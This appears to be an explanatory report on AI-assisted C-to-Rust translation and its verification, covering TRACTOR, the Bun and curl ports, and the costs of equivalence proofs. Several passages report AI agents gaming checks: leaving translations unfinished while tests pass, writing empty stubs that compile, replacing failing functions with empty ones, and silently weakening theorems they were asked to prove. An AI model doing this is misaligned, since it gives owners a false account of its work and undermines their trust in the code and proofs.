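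Other tools try to infer ownership from C2Rust's output. An analysis could establish that `running_total` only reads `a`, and that it allocates `t` and gives it to the caller. Establishing that `n` is the length of `a` is harder, because that depends on what every caller passes. One such tool, Crown, could convert neither pointer because it doesn't handle pointers to arrays. And if other C code still calls the function, the function's first line can't change. For that reason, Crown changed nothing in dozens of small test programs in *Agentic C to Rust translation* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026).

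A language model can instead write a new function from the C:

```rust
fn running_total(a: &[i32]) -> Vec<i32> {
    let mut t = Vec::new();
    let mut sum: i32 = 0;
    for x in a {
        sum += x;
        t.push(sum);
    }
    t
}
```

A Rust programmer might well have written this. But models can choose a library function that only seems equivalent. In one of Farrukh and colleagues' tests, the C code called `fputs`, which stops writing at the first zero byte, and the model replaced it with a Rust function that writes everything. Models also leave work unfinished. An agent told to translate a 1,212-line program in one go produced Rust that compiled and passed its tests, but the agent had translated only 64% of the functions and 3% of the original test cases.

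The compiler catches many other mistakes. If the model had returned a reference to `t` instead of `t` itself, the list would have disappeared when the function ended. The compiler would have rejected this with a message naming the variable, and the model could have tried again. Intel's translator starts each file with a line that forbids unsafe code. In *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) used it on 112,000 lines of C. With the compiler's feedback, the model never needed more than five attempts to get a piece of code to compile. However, some of the file-handling functions it wrote were empty stubs, which also compile.

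The last step is to compare the translation with the original. Both versions of `running_total` turn 3, 4, 5 into 3, 7, 12, but they differ in at least two situations:

- If the computer runs out of memory, the C function returns `NULL` and the caller can recover. The Rust program stops.
- If a total exceeds 2,147,483,647, the C standard permits anything to happen. Rust stops in a debugging build and by default wraps round to a negative number in a release build.

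Tests on ordinary data would reveal neither difference. Fuzzing would probably find the one that appears with large totals, but it is unlikely to exhaust the memory and so reveal the other. *Heimdall* (2026), which describes a tool for translating small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, notes that nearly all translation systems rely on fuzzing or generated tests, so they miss some differences.

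### DARPA's TRACTOR programme

DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) in July 2024 in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and For All*. It wants the programme to produce automatic translations as good as the code a skilled Rust developer would write. Wallach (2026), the programme's manager, argues in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* that rewriting by hand is too expensive, citing an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines of code.

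Six teams started work in June 2025, and their approaches differ widely. Intel's software selects which function to translate next and what to show the model, and the model only writes the code. In ACTOR, Schesch, of Amazon, and Ernst, of the University of Washington, instead give an agent the whole program and a prompt of at most 536 words, and tell it to test its translation against the original C.

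Two other teams want to prove their translations correct. One, led by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, received $5 million (Barrett-Wilt, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*). The other, led by the software company Galois, is building a translator and a separate equivalence checker (Galois, *CRISP & CLEAR*). Aarno Labs (2025) announced an award for a multi-stage translator.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the results. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes how the laboratory measures correctness, safety, speed and style. A translation counts as correct if it gives the same results as the C program on every test, but the paper does not claim that the two programs are equivalent.

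The programs in the first test set don't use memory that they must allocate and free. Those in the second set do, and they also have several pointers to the same data. Neither set includes programs that do several things at once, as many critical systems do. There are also three larger projects: a noise generator for computer graphics, the digital-signature software SPHINCS+, and a modified version of libgit2, a library of about 100,000 lines that implements the version-control system Git.

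### How success varies with program size

Farrukh and colleagues report that, in the programme's first evaluation, the teams passed an average of 82.2% of the first set. The best team passed 98.7% and the worst 48.0%.

Schesch and Ernst later published results for larger programs. The table compares ACTOR, running on Amazon's Kiro agent, with C2Rust and with a language model given only one attempt.

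| Programs | Average lines of C | ACTOR | GPT-5.4, one attempt | C2Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 41 | 123 of 123 | 103 of 123 | 123 of 123 |
| Second set, written as tests | 241 | 31 of 42 | 26 of 42 | 38 of 42 |
| Second set, from real projects | 524 | 42 of 44 | 25 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Noise generator | 380 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| SPHINCS+, in 128 configurations | 6,611 | 128 of 128 | 0 of 128 | 0 of 128 |

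C2Rust does well on the small programs because it copies the C literally, but 70% of its output is unsafe. ACTOR's best result is on the largest program, which suggests that size is not the main obstacle up to a few thousand lines. SPHINCS+ is also unusually easy to check, because one wrong bit changes the whole signature. When Schesch and Ernst removed the step in which the agent tests its own work, only 36 of the 128 configurations passed. The choice of agent also mattered, and ACTOR passed 44 with OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4.

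Arvinte and Cornelius ran Intel's translator on 80 projects of 150 to 3,000 lines from the second set. It fully translated 75 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 70 with GPT-5.4. Farrukh and colleagues' own system, ORBIT, succeeded on 22 of their 24 programs, which averaged 1,603 lines.

Both of those systems could use tests to correct their translations, which makes the task easier. Schesch and Ernst measured this effect on 87 projects from CRUST-Bench, a separate set of C programs with Rust tests. ACTOR passed 56 when it could not see the tests and 82 when it could. In 21 of the 26 additional projects, passing required behaviour that the C program didn't have, such as leaving out a line break that the C prints, so the tests were acting as a specification. An owner whose old program has few tests can expect results closer to the lower figure, although ACTOR's translations were faithful to the C in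 many of the projects it failed.

The results get much worse at 100,000 lines. When DARPA's evaluators tried all six translators on libgit2, "only one out of six teams produced something even close to correct". Schesch and Ernst, who quote the evaluators, built that team's translator.

Intel's team translated a command-line program built on libgit2 without using its tests. The translation used about $2,500 in AI fees and produced 116,000 lines of Rust that compiled and contained no unsafe code. The `git help` command worked, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately, partly because the program compared two objects' addresses instead of their contents. An engineer working with an AI agent then spent eight hours and another $6.50 on repairs. After that, the program completed its benchmark script without crashing, and `git blame` gave exactly the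 right output on Git's own source code. The repair was cheap, but these results don't show how many bugs remain in the commands whose output nobody checked.

### What a finished translation guarantees

A program written entirely in safe Rust, including all its libraries, cannot read or write outside an array, use memory it has freed, or let two threads change the same data at once without coordination.

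Few translations fully meet that condition. While part of a program remains in C, the Rust functions that the C code calls must accept raw pointers, and the code that handles those pointers is unsafe. About half of ACTOR's output for the TRACTOR programs was unsafe, mostly for this reason, compared with 1% for CRUST-Bench, where no C code calls the Rust. Intel's translator puts the unsafe code in separate wrappers, which the owner can delete once the whole program is in Rust.

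Counting unsafe lines can mislead too. Okhravi and colleagues found that one team's translator wrote a safe function and an unsafe wrapper for it, as intended, but the wrapper contained a complete copy of the function's code and never called the safe version.

Safe programs can also stop unexpectedly. Wallach points out that in November 2025, Rust code that didn't handle a missing value caused an outage at Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) found that translation can create new risks of such panics, slow the code and cause problems with threads. None of the three automatic translators it evaluated consistently matched human translators.

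As with the USB camera code, a faithful translation keeps the original's logic errors, but departing from the original may change behaviour that somebody depends on. Wallach shows a C program in which an overlong password can overwrite the variable that records whether the password check succeeded, so a wrong password gets the user in. Google's Gemini translated the program into Rust without this flaw, a change in behaviour that any owner would want.

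Other differences are harder to judge. Several of ACTOR's translations failed tests because they accepted long inputs that the original C silently truncated. Schesch and Ernst think the new behaviour is arguably better, but another program might rely on the truncation. Okhravi and colleagues consider it most dangerous when a translator changes behaviour without telling the developer.

### What a proof of equivalence would add to the cost

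A proof can cover the inputs that tests miss. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) presents R2C2, a tool for producing such proofs. C and Rust have no common mathematical definition, so the tool first compiles both programs into LLVM IR, an intermediate language that compilers for both languages can produce. An agent then proves in Rocq that the Rust program refines the C program, which means, as in the seL4 proof, that the Rust never does anything the C doesn't allow. Where the C program's behaviour is undefined, the Rust may do anything, including stop.

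For `running_total`, the proof would use the C program as the specification. It would treat the C pointer with its length and the Rust reference as two representations of the same list of numbers. It would then show that after i rounds of the loop, both programs have the same sum and have stored the same i totals. Each round preserves this, so both programs return the same list.

The proof would still fail where the function allocates memory, because the C version can return `NULL` and the Rust version can't. Kim and colleagues found the same difference in two of the translations they checked. An owner who doesn't care about this difference could change the tool's model so that memory never runs out.

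Kim and colleagues tested R2C2 on AI translations of 519 C programs averaging just 13.3 lines. It proved 486 translations correct and reported differences in 26, of which three were real. Two of the three involved memory, and the third appeared only for a string of more than four billion characters. The other 23 were false alarms, caused by inputs for which the C program's behaviour is undefined but its compiled form gives a definite result. The remaining seven programs used features the tool doesn't support, such as data structures that contain others of the same kind. An older tool, which checks only a limited number of loop iterations, approved 158 of the same translations.

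Each check cost $2.91 and took 23 minutes on average. The most expensive, for a program with three nested loops, cost $44 and took over five and a half hours. On seven of the hardest programs, GPT-6 Astra, a more powerful model than the one Kim and colleagues normally used, finished about a fifth faster but cost nearly six times as much.

The average cost divided by the average length is about 22 cents per line of C. The table compares this with the cost of the translations themselves.

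| Work | AI cost per thousand lines |
|---|---|
| Translation and testing by ACTOR, on Kiro | $2 |
| Translation by Intel's system, without tests | $23 |
| Proof of equivalence by R2C2 | $220 |

By these figures, a proof costs 10 to 110 times as much as the translation it checks. Proofs for a million lines would cost $220,000 if the cost per line stayed the same, but it probably wouldn't. The largest program Kim and colleagues tried, a 312-line image library, took 19.6 hours, about twice as long per line as the small ones. The xv6 proof cost up to $31 per line, which is another reason not to extrapolate from 13-line programs, though it established much more than equivalence.

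The $220 also leaves out the time Kim and colleagues spent deciding by hand which inputs were valid for each program and checking whether every reported difference was real. Their tool would need more development before it could handle most legacy software. It models only 25 C library functions, and its proofs can fail if the Rust reads a file in one step where the C used several.

Better tests are a cheaper alternative to proofs. Intel's team had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 C libraries, at an average cost of $13 each. The tests exercised an average of 88% of each library's branches, the alternative paths a program can take at each decision. At 22 cents per line, proving a 400-line library, about the average size in that set, would cost about $88. An owner could test everything and pay for proofs only where a missed difference between the C and the Rust would do the most harm.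 Wallach suggests that parsers, the code that reads files and messages from outside, should be the top security priority, since attackers can reach them first.

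## What rewriting a large codebase with AI has cost

The translation prices in the previous section come from research projects. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used AI agents to port Bun, a much larger program, and the new version is now in everyday use. Bun runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside the browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month.

Bun was originally 535,496 lines of Zig. In Zig, as in C, programmers must free memory themselves, and mistakes in doing this kept causing Bun to crash or leak memory. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that AI agents took 11 days to produce a Rust version that passed all of Bun's tests. At list prices, the AI work cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of Zig.

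Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The agents used an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic's staff don't pay for their tokens, so the $165,000 is what an outsider would have paid.

### How the agents ported it

Sumner wanted the Rust code to follow the Zig almost line by line, so that people who knew the old code could maintain the new code. Before the agents started, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each common Zig pattern into Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide.

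The agents also needed to know how long each piece of data must stay in memory, which Rust calls its lifetime. The Zig code didn't record this, so agents traced how the program used every field of every data structure and entered a proposed lifetime for each field in a table. Two other agents checked each difficult entry.

After a trial on three files, Sumner started the agents on all 1,448. Within two minutes they were interfering with each other's unfinished work, because they shared one copy of the code and some ran commands that set aside or discarded changes. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once.

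One agent wrote each change and two others reviewed it. The reviewers were told to assume the change was wrong, and they didn't see the author's reasoning. In one case, a reviewer caught a memory error in new code that called a library to close a connection. The library closes the connection slightly after the call, but Rust freed the connection's memory as soon as the function had finished with it, so the library would have used freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled because the compiler can't check what a C library does with a pointer.

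After the agents had translated every file, the program still didn't compile, and fixing its structure revealed about 16,000 errors. Some agents removed the errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the agents stopped doing this within hours.

### The tests that made it possible

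The agents then worked through Bun's test suite, which on Linux contains 60,624 tests that make nearly 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the Rust version once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, with no tests skipped or deleted.

The tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript that Bun runs, so they don't depend on the language Bun itself is written in. The agents could use them on the Rust version without translating them.

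Few legacy systems have comparable tests. Bun's purpose is to run scripts, so a script can test almost everything it does. Tests for a C program often call its internal functions directly, so someone has to translate the tests along with the code, and may make the same mistake in both. Software that controls a substation or settles payments overnight also depends on equipment, databases and other programs that the tests must imitate. Much old software was written before automated testing was common, and writing tests for it now is hard because someone must first find out what it should do.

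Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, names two other conditions for repeating Sumner's success. The owner needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, and must be willing to spend a lot on tokens without knowing how well the port will work. An owner whose original programmers have retired may not be able to find such an engineer.

### What the $165,000 covers

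The bill consists of three parts, at the prices for Claude Fable 5 given earlier:

- 5.9 billion uncached input tokens: $59,000
- 72 billion cached input tokens: $72,000
- 690 million output tokens: $34,500

The same tokens would cost about $89,000, or 17 cents per line, at Fable 5.2's later prices. Verifying xv6 would have cost $31 per line at Fable 5's prices, a hundred times as much as porting a line of Bun.

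Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to port it by hand. That would cost $417,000 to $735,000 at the two seL4 pay rates, only about 2.5 to 4.5 times the AI bill. The estimate may be optimistic, since each engineer would have to translate and debug about 700 lines every working day. Wallach cites a far higher industry estimate for rewriting software by hand, which works out at $1,000 per line. AI made the port either a few times or a few thousand times cheaper, depending on which estimate is right.

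For Sumner, the time mattered more than the money. A year-long port would have meant a year without bug fixes or new features, so the team would never have started one.

The $165,000 doesn't include Sumner's own time, which at 11 working days would add only one or two cents per line. It also leaves out all work after the merge, including 11 rounds of AI security review and fixing bugs the port introduced. The first stable release in Rust came on August 20, 14 weeks after the merge. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists a series of missed release dates, starting with July 7. Piirainen also counted about 15,800 changes by Bun's AI bot in a single month, more than twice as many as the whole port took.

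Much of that work had nothing to do with the port. Bun's release notes (2026) list many new features and more than 2,900 issues fixed since version 1.3. Sumner doesn't say what the later work on the port cost, so the 31 cents covers only a version that passed its tests, and a version ready for release cost more.

### How good the new version is

By July, Sumner's team knew of 19 things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One involved a check that programmers call an assertion. Simplified, the two versions were:

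```
// Zig
assert(add_file(graph, name) == expected_position);

// Rust
debug_assert!(add_file(graph, name) == expected_position);
```

Each line adds a file to a list and then checks that it is in the right place. The Zig program always adds the file, but Rust removes `debug_assert!` and everything inside its brackets from the version that users receive. That version never added the file, so some running web pages broke when a programmer edited them. The debugging version that Bun's developers use worked correctly.

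Another regression in the port exposed an old bug. Bun stores long file names in blocks, and an agent had left a placeholder in the code that sets the block size. This cut the number of names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit and triggered a bug that the agents had copied from the Zig code, which made the program try to write one place past the end of an array. Rust's bounds check stopped the program. The Zig version had no such check on Mac and Linux and would have overwritten whatever came next in memory.

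Sumner says the rewrite also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version, ranging from crashes and memory leaks to help text in the wrong colour. In one test, the old version used 6.7 gigabytes of memory after 2,000 repetitions of a task, while the new one levelled off at 0.6. Prisma, a company that runs Bun on its servers, had serious problems in the old version with a memory leak and with database connections that locked up after a pause. Both problems disappeared when it tested an early Rust build.

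About 4% of the Rust code is inside unsafe blocks, most of which are a single line that calls a C library or handles a pointer from C++. The code that the agents didn't port leaves a larger gap in memory safety. About a fifth of Bun's own code is C++, and Bun also contains several large C and C++ libraries, including the engine that runs JavaScript. A memory error in any of this code can still corrupt the whole program.

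### Andrew Kelley's objections

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, admits in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that he had doubted AI could manage such a port, but he disputes much of what Sumner concludes from it. He is hardly neutral, since Bun was probably the best-known program written in Zig, and its donations of $60,000 a year to Zig's foundation stopped after Anthropic bought Bun.

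Kelley's main objection is that the tests missed so many bugs in the Zig version that there is little reason to trust them to catch the bugs in a million lines of unreviewed Rust. Sumner's post, published a day earlier, partly answers this. Two AI reviewers checked each change, and Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original. Testing the port was also easier, because the tests only had to show that the new version behaved like the old one, bugs included. But the 19 regressions show that the tests still missed some differences. Kelley is right that passing the tests didn't make the port safe to release, and Sumner didn't release it at that point.

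Kelley also argues that Sumner credits Rust with improvements that the team could have made in Zig:

- **Speed.** Sumner attributes a gain of 2% to 5% to a technique that optimises code across languages. Kelley replies that Zig had supported it for as long as Bun had existed.
- **Size.** The Linux version shrank by 18 megabytes, but the port accounted for only about 7 of them. Sumner agrees that even this reduction came largely from Bun's overuse of one Zig feature.
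- **Bugs.** Kelley thinks that projects mainly get rid of bugs by putting engineers to work on them, and that Bun's team had preferred to add features.

Any team that goes through its whole program with 64 agents will probably find bugs, whatever language it ends up with. Still, Rust's automatic memory clean-up explains some of the gains. Sumner's team tried to fix one large leak in Zig and gave up because they couldn't be confident that every piece of code freed its memory exactly once.

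Sumner and Kelley also disagree about whether the team fuzzed the Zig version. Sumner writes that it did so around the clock, while Kelley says Bun's developers told the Zig team they weren't fuzzing at all. Kelley also asks how long the new version takes to compile, a wait its developers face every day. The Zig compiler, which is about the same size as the old Bun, builds from scratch in 16 seconds. Sumner's post doesn't give a compile time for Bun.

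Other companies have since started using the new version. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on it since June. *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026) describes moving the hosting service Trigger.dev to version 1.4.4 in October. That version included fixes for newly announced security problems. One was a compromised certificate that Bun had trusted, a problem that no choice of programming language would have prevented.

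### Other large ports

The best comparison for a rewrite from C is curl, a program and library that much other software uses to transfer data over the internet. In November 2026, a developer published a Rust version. *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that AI agents converted 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks. The developer put the cost at $8,600, or about 5 cents per line of C.

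Stenberg, who leads the curl project, points out that the AI had a lot of help. Its models had trained on curl's code for years, and curl has thorough documentation and thousands of tests. While the agents worked, his team fixed about 200 bugs in the original, and the Rust version included none of those fixes.

GitHub moved the program behind its Copilot coding assistant to Rust too. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) says a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) says headlines credited the work to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens. The original was in TypeScript, which is already memory-safe, so this port shows the cost of translation but not its effect on memory safety.

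| Program | Original language | Lines of Rust | AI cost | Per original line | Per line of Rust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Zig | 780,000 | $165,000 | 31 cents | 21 cents | In wide use |
| Copilot runtime | TypeScript | Over 800,000 | $120,000 | Not known | Up to 15 cents | In production |
| curl | C | 340,000 | $8,600 | 5 cents | 3 cents | Future unclear |
| Program built on libgit2 (Intel) | C | 116,000 | $2,500 | 2 cents | 2 cents | Compiled, but needed repairs |

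Companies put only the two expensive ports into production. The choice of model may explain some of the difference in cost, but Bun's agents also spent much of their effort on reviewing and testing. An owner of critical software would want at least that much review and testing, so 31 cents is probably a better guide for them than 5 cents.

None of these programs was written in COBOL. Google has also used AI to rewrite a small C library for reading GIF images. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the new version was as fast as the old one, but that AI translation still needs human oversight.

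Van Deursen's *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* quotes a more ambitious target from a Microsoft job advertisement, "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code", and calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers could modernise millions of lines within months. Up to the merge, Sumner worked faster than Microsoft's target. But the port took three and a half months to reach a stable release, and a whole team worked on Bun for much of that time.

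### A hundred million lines for $100 million

Bradley and Sastry, in *The Great Refactor*, propose doing this on a much larger scale. They want a new non-profit organisation to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030, for about $100 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, published the proposal in August 2025. Its budget comes to about $1 per line:

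| Item | Cost over five years | Per line |
|---|---|---|
| 43 staff | $69.9 million | 70 cents |
| Grants to the libraries' maintainers | $10 million | 10 cents |
| Rent, legal work, travel and other overheads | $8.25 million | 8 cents |
| AI | $5 million | 5 cents |
| Outside security testing and rewards for finding bugs | $5 million | 5 cents |
| **Total** | **$98.15 million** | **98 cents** |

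The AI budget matches the curl port's cost per line. At Bun's 31 cents per line, AI would cost $31 million instead of $5 million, raising the total to about $124 million. The project would still be viable, because most of the money pays for people.

The lack of human checking is a bigger worry. The budget pays for 15 Rust engineers to validate the translations. Each would have to validate about 5,300 lines of original code every working day for five years, or more than 650 an hour. Nobody can review unfamiliar code carefully at that speed, so the engineers would have to rely on automated comparison and read only the riskiest parts. Bradley and Sastry plan for automated checks and prefer libraries that already have good tests, but they concede that even extensive tests may not show that a translation matches the original.

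They estimate that the project would save $2 billion. They assume that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000, that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that each exploited vulnerability causes $4.8 million of damage, and that 70% of vulnerabilities are memory errors. On these assumptions, preventing one memory vulnerability saves $27,000, made up of the $3,000 repair and $24,000 in expected damage (0.5% of $4.8 million).

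Saving $2 billion at $27,000 per vulnerability means preventing about 74,000 memory vulnerabilities, a number Bradley and Sastry don't state. If those are 70% of the total, the 100 million lines must contain about 106,000 vulnerabilities of all kinds, or roughly one per thousand lines.

That density is plausible for curl. By mid-November 2026, Stenberg's team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in less than a year, about one for every 2,300 lines. By Stenberg's count, Rust would probably have prevented only 14 of them, or 17%. If that share were typical, the $2 billion would fall to about $500 million.

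Even that is five times the project's cost, but the estimate assumes that everyone switches to the new libraries. If some didn't, the project would still break even if it prevented about 3,600 memory vulnerabilities, which is 5% of the number Bradley and Sastry's figures imply, or 20% if curl's lower share is typical. The $27,000 is also very uncertain, because the damage varies enormously between vulnerabilities. Bradley and Sastry put the cost of Heartbleed, a memory error in OpenSSL, at $500 million or more, while a flaw in a rarely used library may harm nobody.

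Some maintainers won't want the new code. Stenberg writes, "I don't believe in rewrites into any language." If every library were as large as curl, the 100 million lines would cover about 540 libraries, and the grants would average less than $20,000 per library over five years. For that money, a maintainer would have to learn Rust and take over a program that AI had written.

The project doesn't appear to have received funding. In June 2026, IFP's web version of the proposal, *The Great Refactor* (2025), still carried a notice that the proposals in its series "need people to build them". A daily.dev summary of an IEEE Spectrum article also lists raising the $100 million among the project's main challenges.

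## Keeping proofs valid and getting the new code into use

A proof applies to one exact version of a program. Whoever maintains a verified library has to repair its proof whenever the code changes, for as long as people use the library.

The `copy_name` function copies a device's name into a 16-byte array. If its owner enlarged the array to 32 bytes and changed the check from `n > 16` to `n > 32`, the new code would be correct, but the old proof would fail because the old specification requires the function to return −1 for a 20-byte name. Someone would have to update the specification and then the proof. A test that copies "pump-4" would still pass unchanged.

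A proof can also fail when the source code hasn't changed. A new compiler may choose different instructions, which breaks a proof about machine code such as xv6's. seL4's main proof is about the C source, so it would survive, but the owner would have to trust the new compiler or compare its output with the C source again. Correcting a mistake in the hardware model can invalidate every proof that relied on the mistake. A new version of the proof assistant may also reject proofs that the old version accepted.

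### What changes to seL4 cost

The seL4 team recorded how much work several changes took while still building the kernel. The last column converts that work to dollars at $139,000 per person-year, the lower of the two seL4 pay rates.

| Change to the kernel | Size of the change | Work to repair the proof | Cost of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations that leave behaviour the same | Small | Low, roughly in proportion to the change | Not reported |
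| A system call that runs a short series of existing calls | One day to design and write | Under one person-week | Under $2,700 |
| Interrupts, address spaces and ARM page tables | Several person-months to design and write | 1.5 to 2 person-years | $209,000 to $278,000 |
| A faster way for one program to reply to another | Under 5% of the code | About one person-year | $139,000 |

The last change was small but took 17% as much work as the original proof. Proofs throughout the kernel relied on invariants about capabilities (the tokens that give a program authority over memory or other programs), and the change violated those invariants. The number of changed lines is a poor predictor of how much work it takes to repair the proofs.

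Gerwin Klein (2015) wrote on the seL4 mailing list that the team had kept its proofs up to date since 2009. He called this "significant work" and said that predicting its cost was "a bit of a black art". The team controlled the cost partly by choosing changes that suited the kernel's existing design. It tried out new features without proofs and left some on an experimental branch for a long time. Anyone who wanted a verified feature or a port to new hardware that wasn't on the team's agenda had to provide enough funding to make it worthwhile, but Klein gave no prices.

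The seL4 team also avoids one of the most common reasons for changing software, because the verified code has no implementation bugs to fix. But when tax law changes, the owner of a tax system has to update the software on time, even if the update breaks many invariants.

By 2021 the proof had grown from 200,000 lines to a million, and seL4 ran on three processor architectures instead of one. *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification* (Klein and Kolanski, 2021) describes how the team limits how much of the proof each change breaks. The security proofs, for example, are about the abstract specification, so many optimisations of the C code don't affect them. The team also avoids relying on details such as the exact size of a page table, which may differ on the next processor. A server checks the proofs after every change and records which version of the proof matches which version of the code.

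Klein and Kolanski conclude that maintaining a proof like this is commercially viable, though "still not cheap". They have an interest in that conclusion, since they had bet their company, Proofcraft, on it. They also say that automatic proof repair was only beginning. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) has since presented an AI prover that writes Isabelle proofs for seL4 theorems and explains each step in ordinary language, so that a person can inspect or repair the proofs.

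### What it cost to re-prove xv6

The xv6 project has the most detailed figures on how agents maintain proofs. Almost any edit to xv6 moves functions to new addresses, which affects every proof that mentions those addresses. Kaashoek and Zeldovich think people probably wouldn't want to repair all of those proofs after every recompile.

During the original 102-day effort, the researchers updated the proof for a new version of the source code 26 times. They could measure 25 of these updates, plus three updates to the official RISC-V model. The costs below assume the project's average of $97 per hour of agent time, at Claude Fable 5's list prices.

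| Update | Agent time | Approximate AI cost |
|---|---|---|
| New xv6 version, cheapest | 2 minutes | $3 |
| New xv6 version, median | 35 minutes | $57 |
| New xv6 version, most expensive | 12.2 hours | $1,200 |
| **All 25 measured xv6 updates** | **39.5 hours** | **$3,800** |
| RISC-V model: memory-mapping bug fixed | 10.9 hours | $1,060 |
| RISC-V model: different handling of axioms | 1.7 hours | $165 |
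| RISC-V model: instruction reads marked separately from data reads | 0.8 hours | $78 |

The median xv6 update took two prompts, and all 25 updates took 1.8% of the project's agent time. Most of the work was mechanical. The researchers had agents write scripts for that work and change the proofs to refer to functions by name instead of by address, so that later updates would need less reasoning.

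The update that took longest, at about 21 times the median, is more relevant to software that keeps gaining features. The C code had gained a check, so a specification had to change as well as the addresses.

At the same pace, there would be about 93 updates a year, which together would take about 7% as much agent time as the original proof. That is a small share, but xv6's behaviour hardly changed during the project. Proofs for a product that gained a feature every month would probably take more work to maintain.

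The hardware figures don't include the harder work of correcting the researchers' own model of shared memory, which is separate from the official RISC-V model. An agent was stuck for two days adapting the buffer-cache proof to the corrected model.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich found it much easier to get agents to write new specifications and proofs than to revise existing ones. Even simple reorganisations needed careful prompting, because agents tended to return to the old design or recreate what already existed.

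*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes similar trouble in another project, where repairs went round in circles, with one correction causing the next error. The model could edit files and run Rocq, but it couldn't see the state of an unfinished proof. It also silently weakened some of the statements it was supposed to prove. This is especially dangerous during maintenance, when a maintainer may assume that a theorem with the same name is unchanged.

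*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. People had begun extending a verified garbage collector, which reclaims memory that a program no longer needs, and OpenAI's Codex repaired the remaining proofs. A person supervised throughout, and clean-up continued after Rocq had accepted the main theorem.

### Whether proofs could keep up with Linux

Linux changes much faster than either kernel. Version 6.19, released in February 2026, contained 14,344 changes from 2,141 developers (Corbet, 2026, *Development statistics for 6.19*). Version 7.3, released on October 18, 2026, contained 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers, 807 of them first-time contributors (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever*).

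The pace is still rising. Rudra (2026), in *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge*, reports a record 19,671 commits during the two-week period for submitting new work to version 7.4, up from the usual 15,000 or so. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, thinks AI tools are the main reason. By November 1 the source tree had 41.6 million lines, including comments and blank lines. It had gained about 455,000 lines of code since 7.3, roughly 68 times the size of xv6.

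Suppose Linux were already fully verified, and updating the proofs for each change in version 7.3 took an agent about 1.6 hours, the average for an xv6 update. The release took about nine weeks, so 20 agents working around the clock could keep up. They would cost about $2.9 million per release at Fable 5's list prices. People would have to write about 118,000 prompts, or 39 per developer.

The companies that depend on Linux could afford that, but the calculation is probably too optimistic. In a much larger kernel, a changed invariant can affect far more proofs. Many Linux changes also add features, whereas most of the xv6 changes fixed bugs. Checking the proofs would also be a problem, because a full check of the xv6 proof takes over an hour and Linux accepts a change about every five minutes. Its maintainers could re-check only the proofs that each change affects.

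Maintainers could reduce the cost by updating the proof once per release instead of after every change. Most proofs also wouldn't depend on about a third of the 7.4 patch, which consists of AMD header files that list hardware registers. Even so, an owner with a limited budget would do better to start with code that changes slowly and has a small interface, such as a decoder for a fixed file format.

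### Why Firefox adopted verified code and few programs use miTLS

A verified or rewritten component protects nobody until people run it. HACL* is a library of encryption functions that its developers proved correct and then compiled to C. Mozilla has used parts of it in Firefox since 2017. The verified web-encryption software miTLS, by contrast, has few users.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes obstacles to adopting both HACL* and miTLS. A compiler generates HACL*'s C code, so it didn't follow the naming, layout and commenting conventions of handwritten code. That made it harder for Firefox to adopt, but engineers could deal with the problem once, within one project. miTLS has a different programming interface from OpenSSL, so every application that switched would need code changes.

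The main difference was how many people had to act. Mozilla's engineers could replace individual encryption functions without changing how the rest of the browser called them. Firefox's users then received the verified code in an ordinary update. miTLS could have spread as widely only if thousands of separate teams had decided that switching was worth the work.

AI can make a replacement match the old interface, but doing so may lose some of the benefit of replacing the code, as the unsafe Rust in ACTOR's translations shows. The replacement also has to work with the owner's existing compiler, hardware and build tools.

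Speed also matters. The verified compiler CompCert can produce slower programs than ordinary compilers because its developers haven't verified the most aggressive optimisations. But Amazon's engineers found that fixing bugs discovered through verification often made their code faster. Proofs also gave them the confidence to try optimisations they would otherwise have thought too risky.

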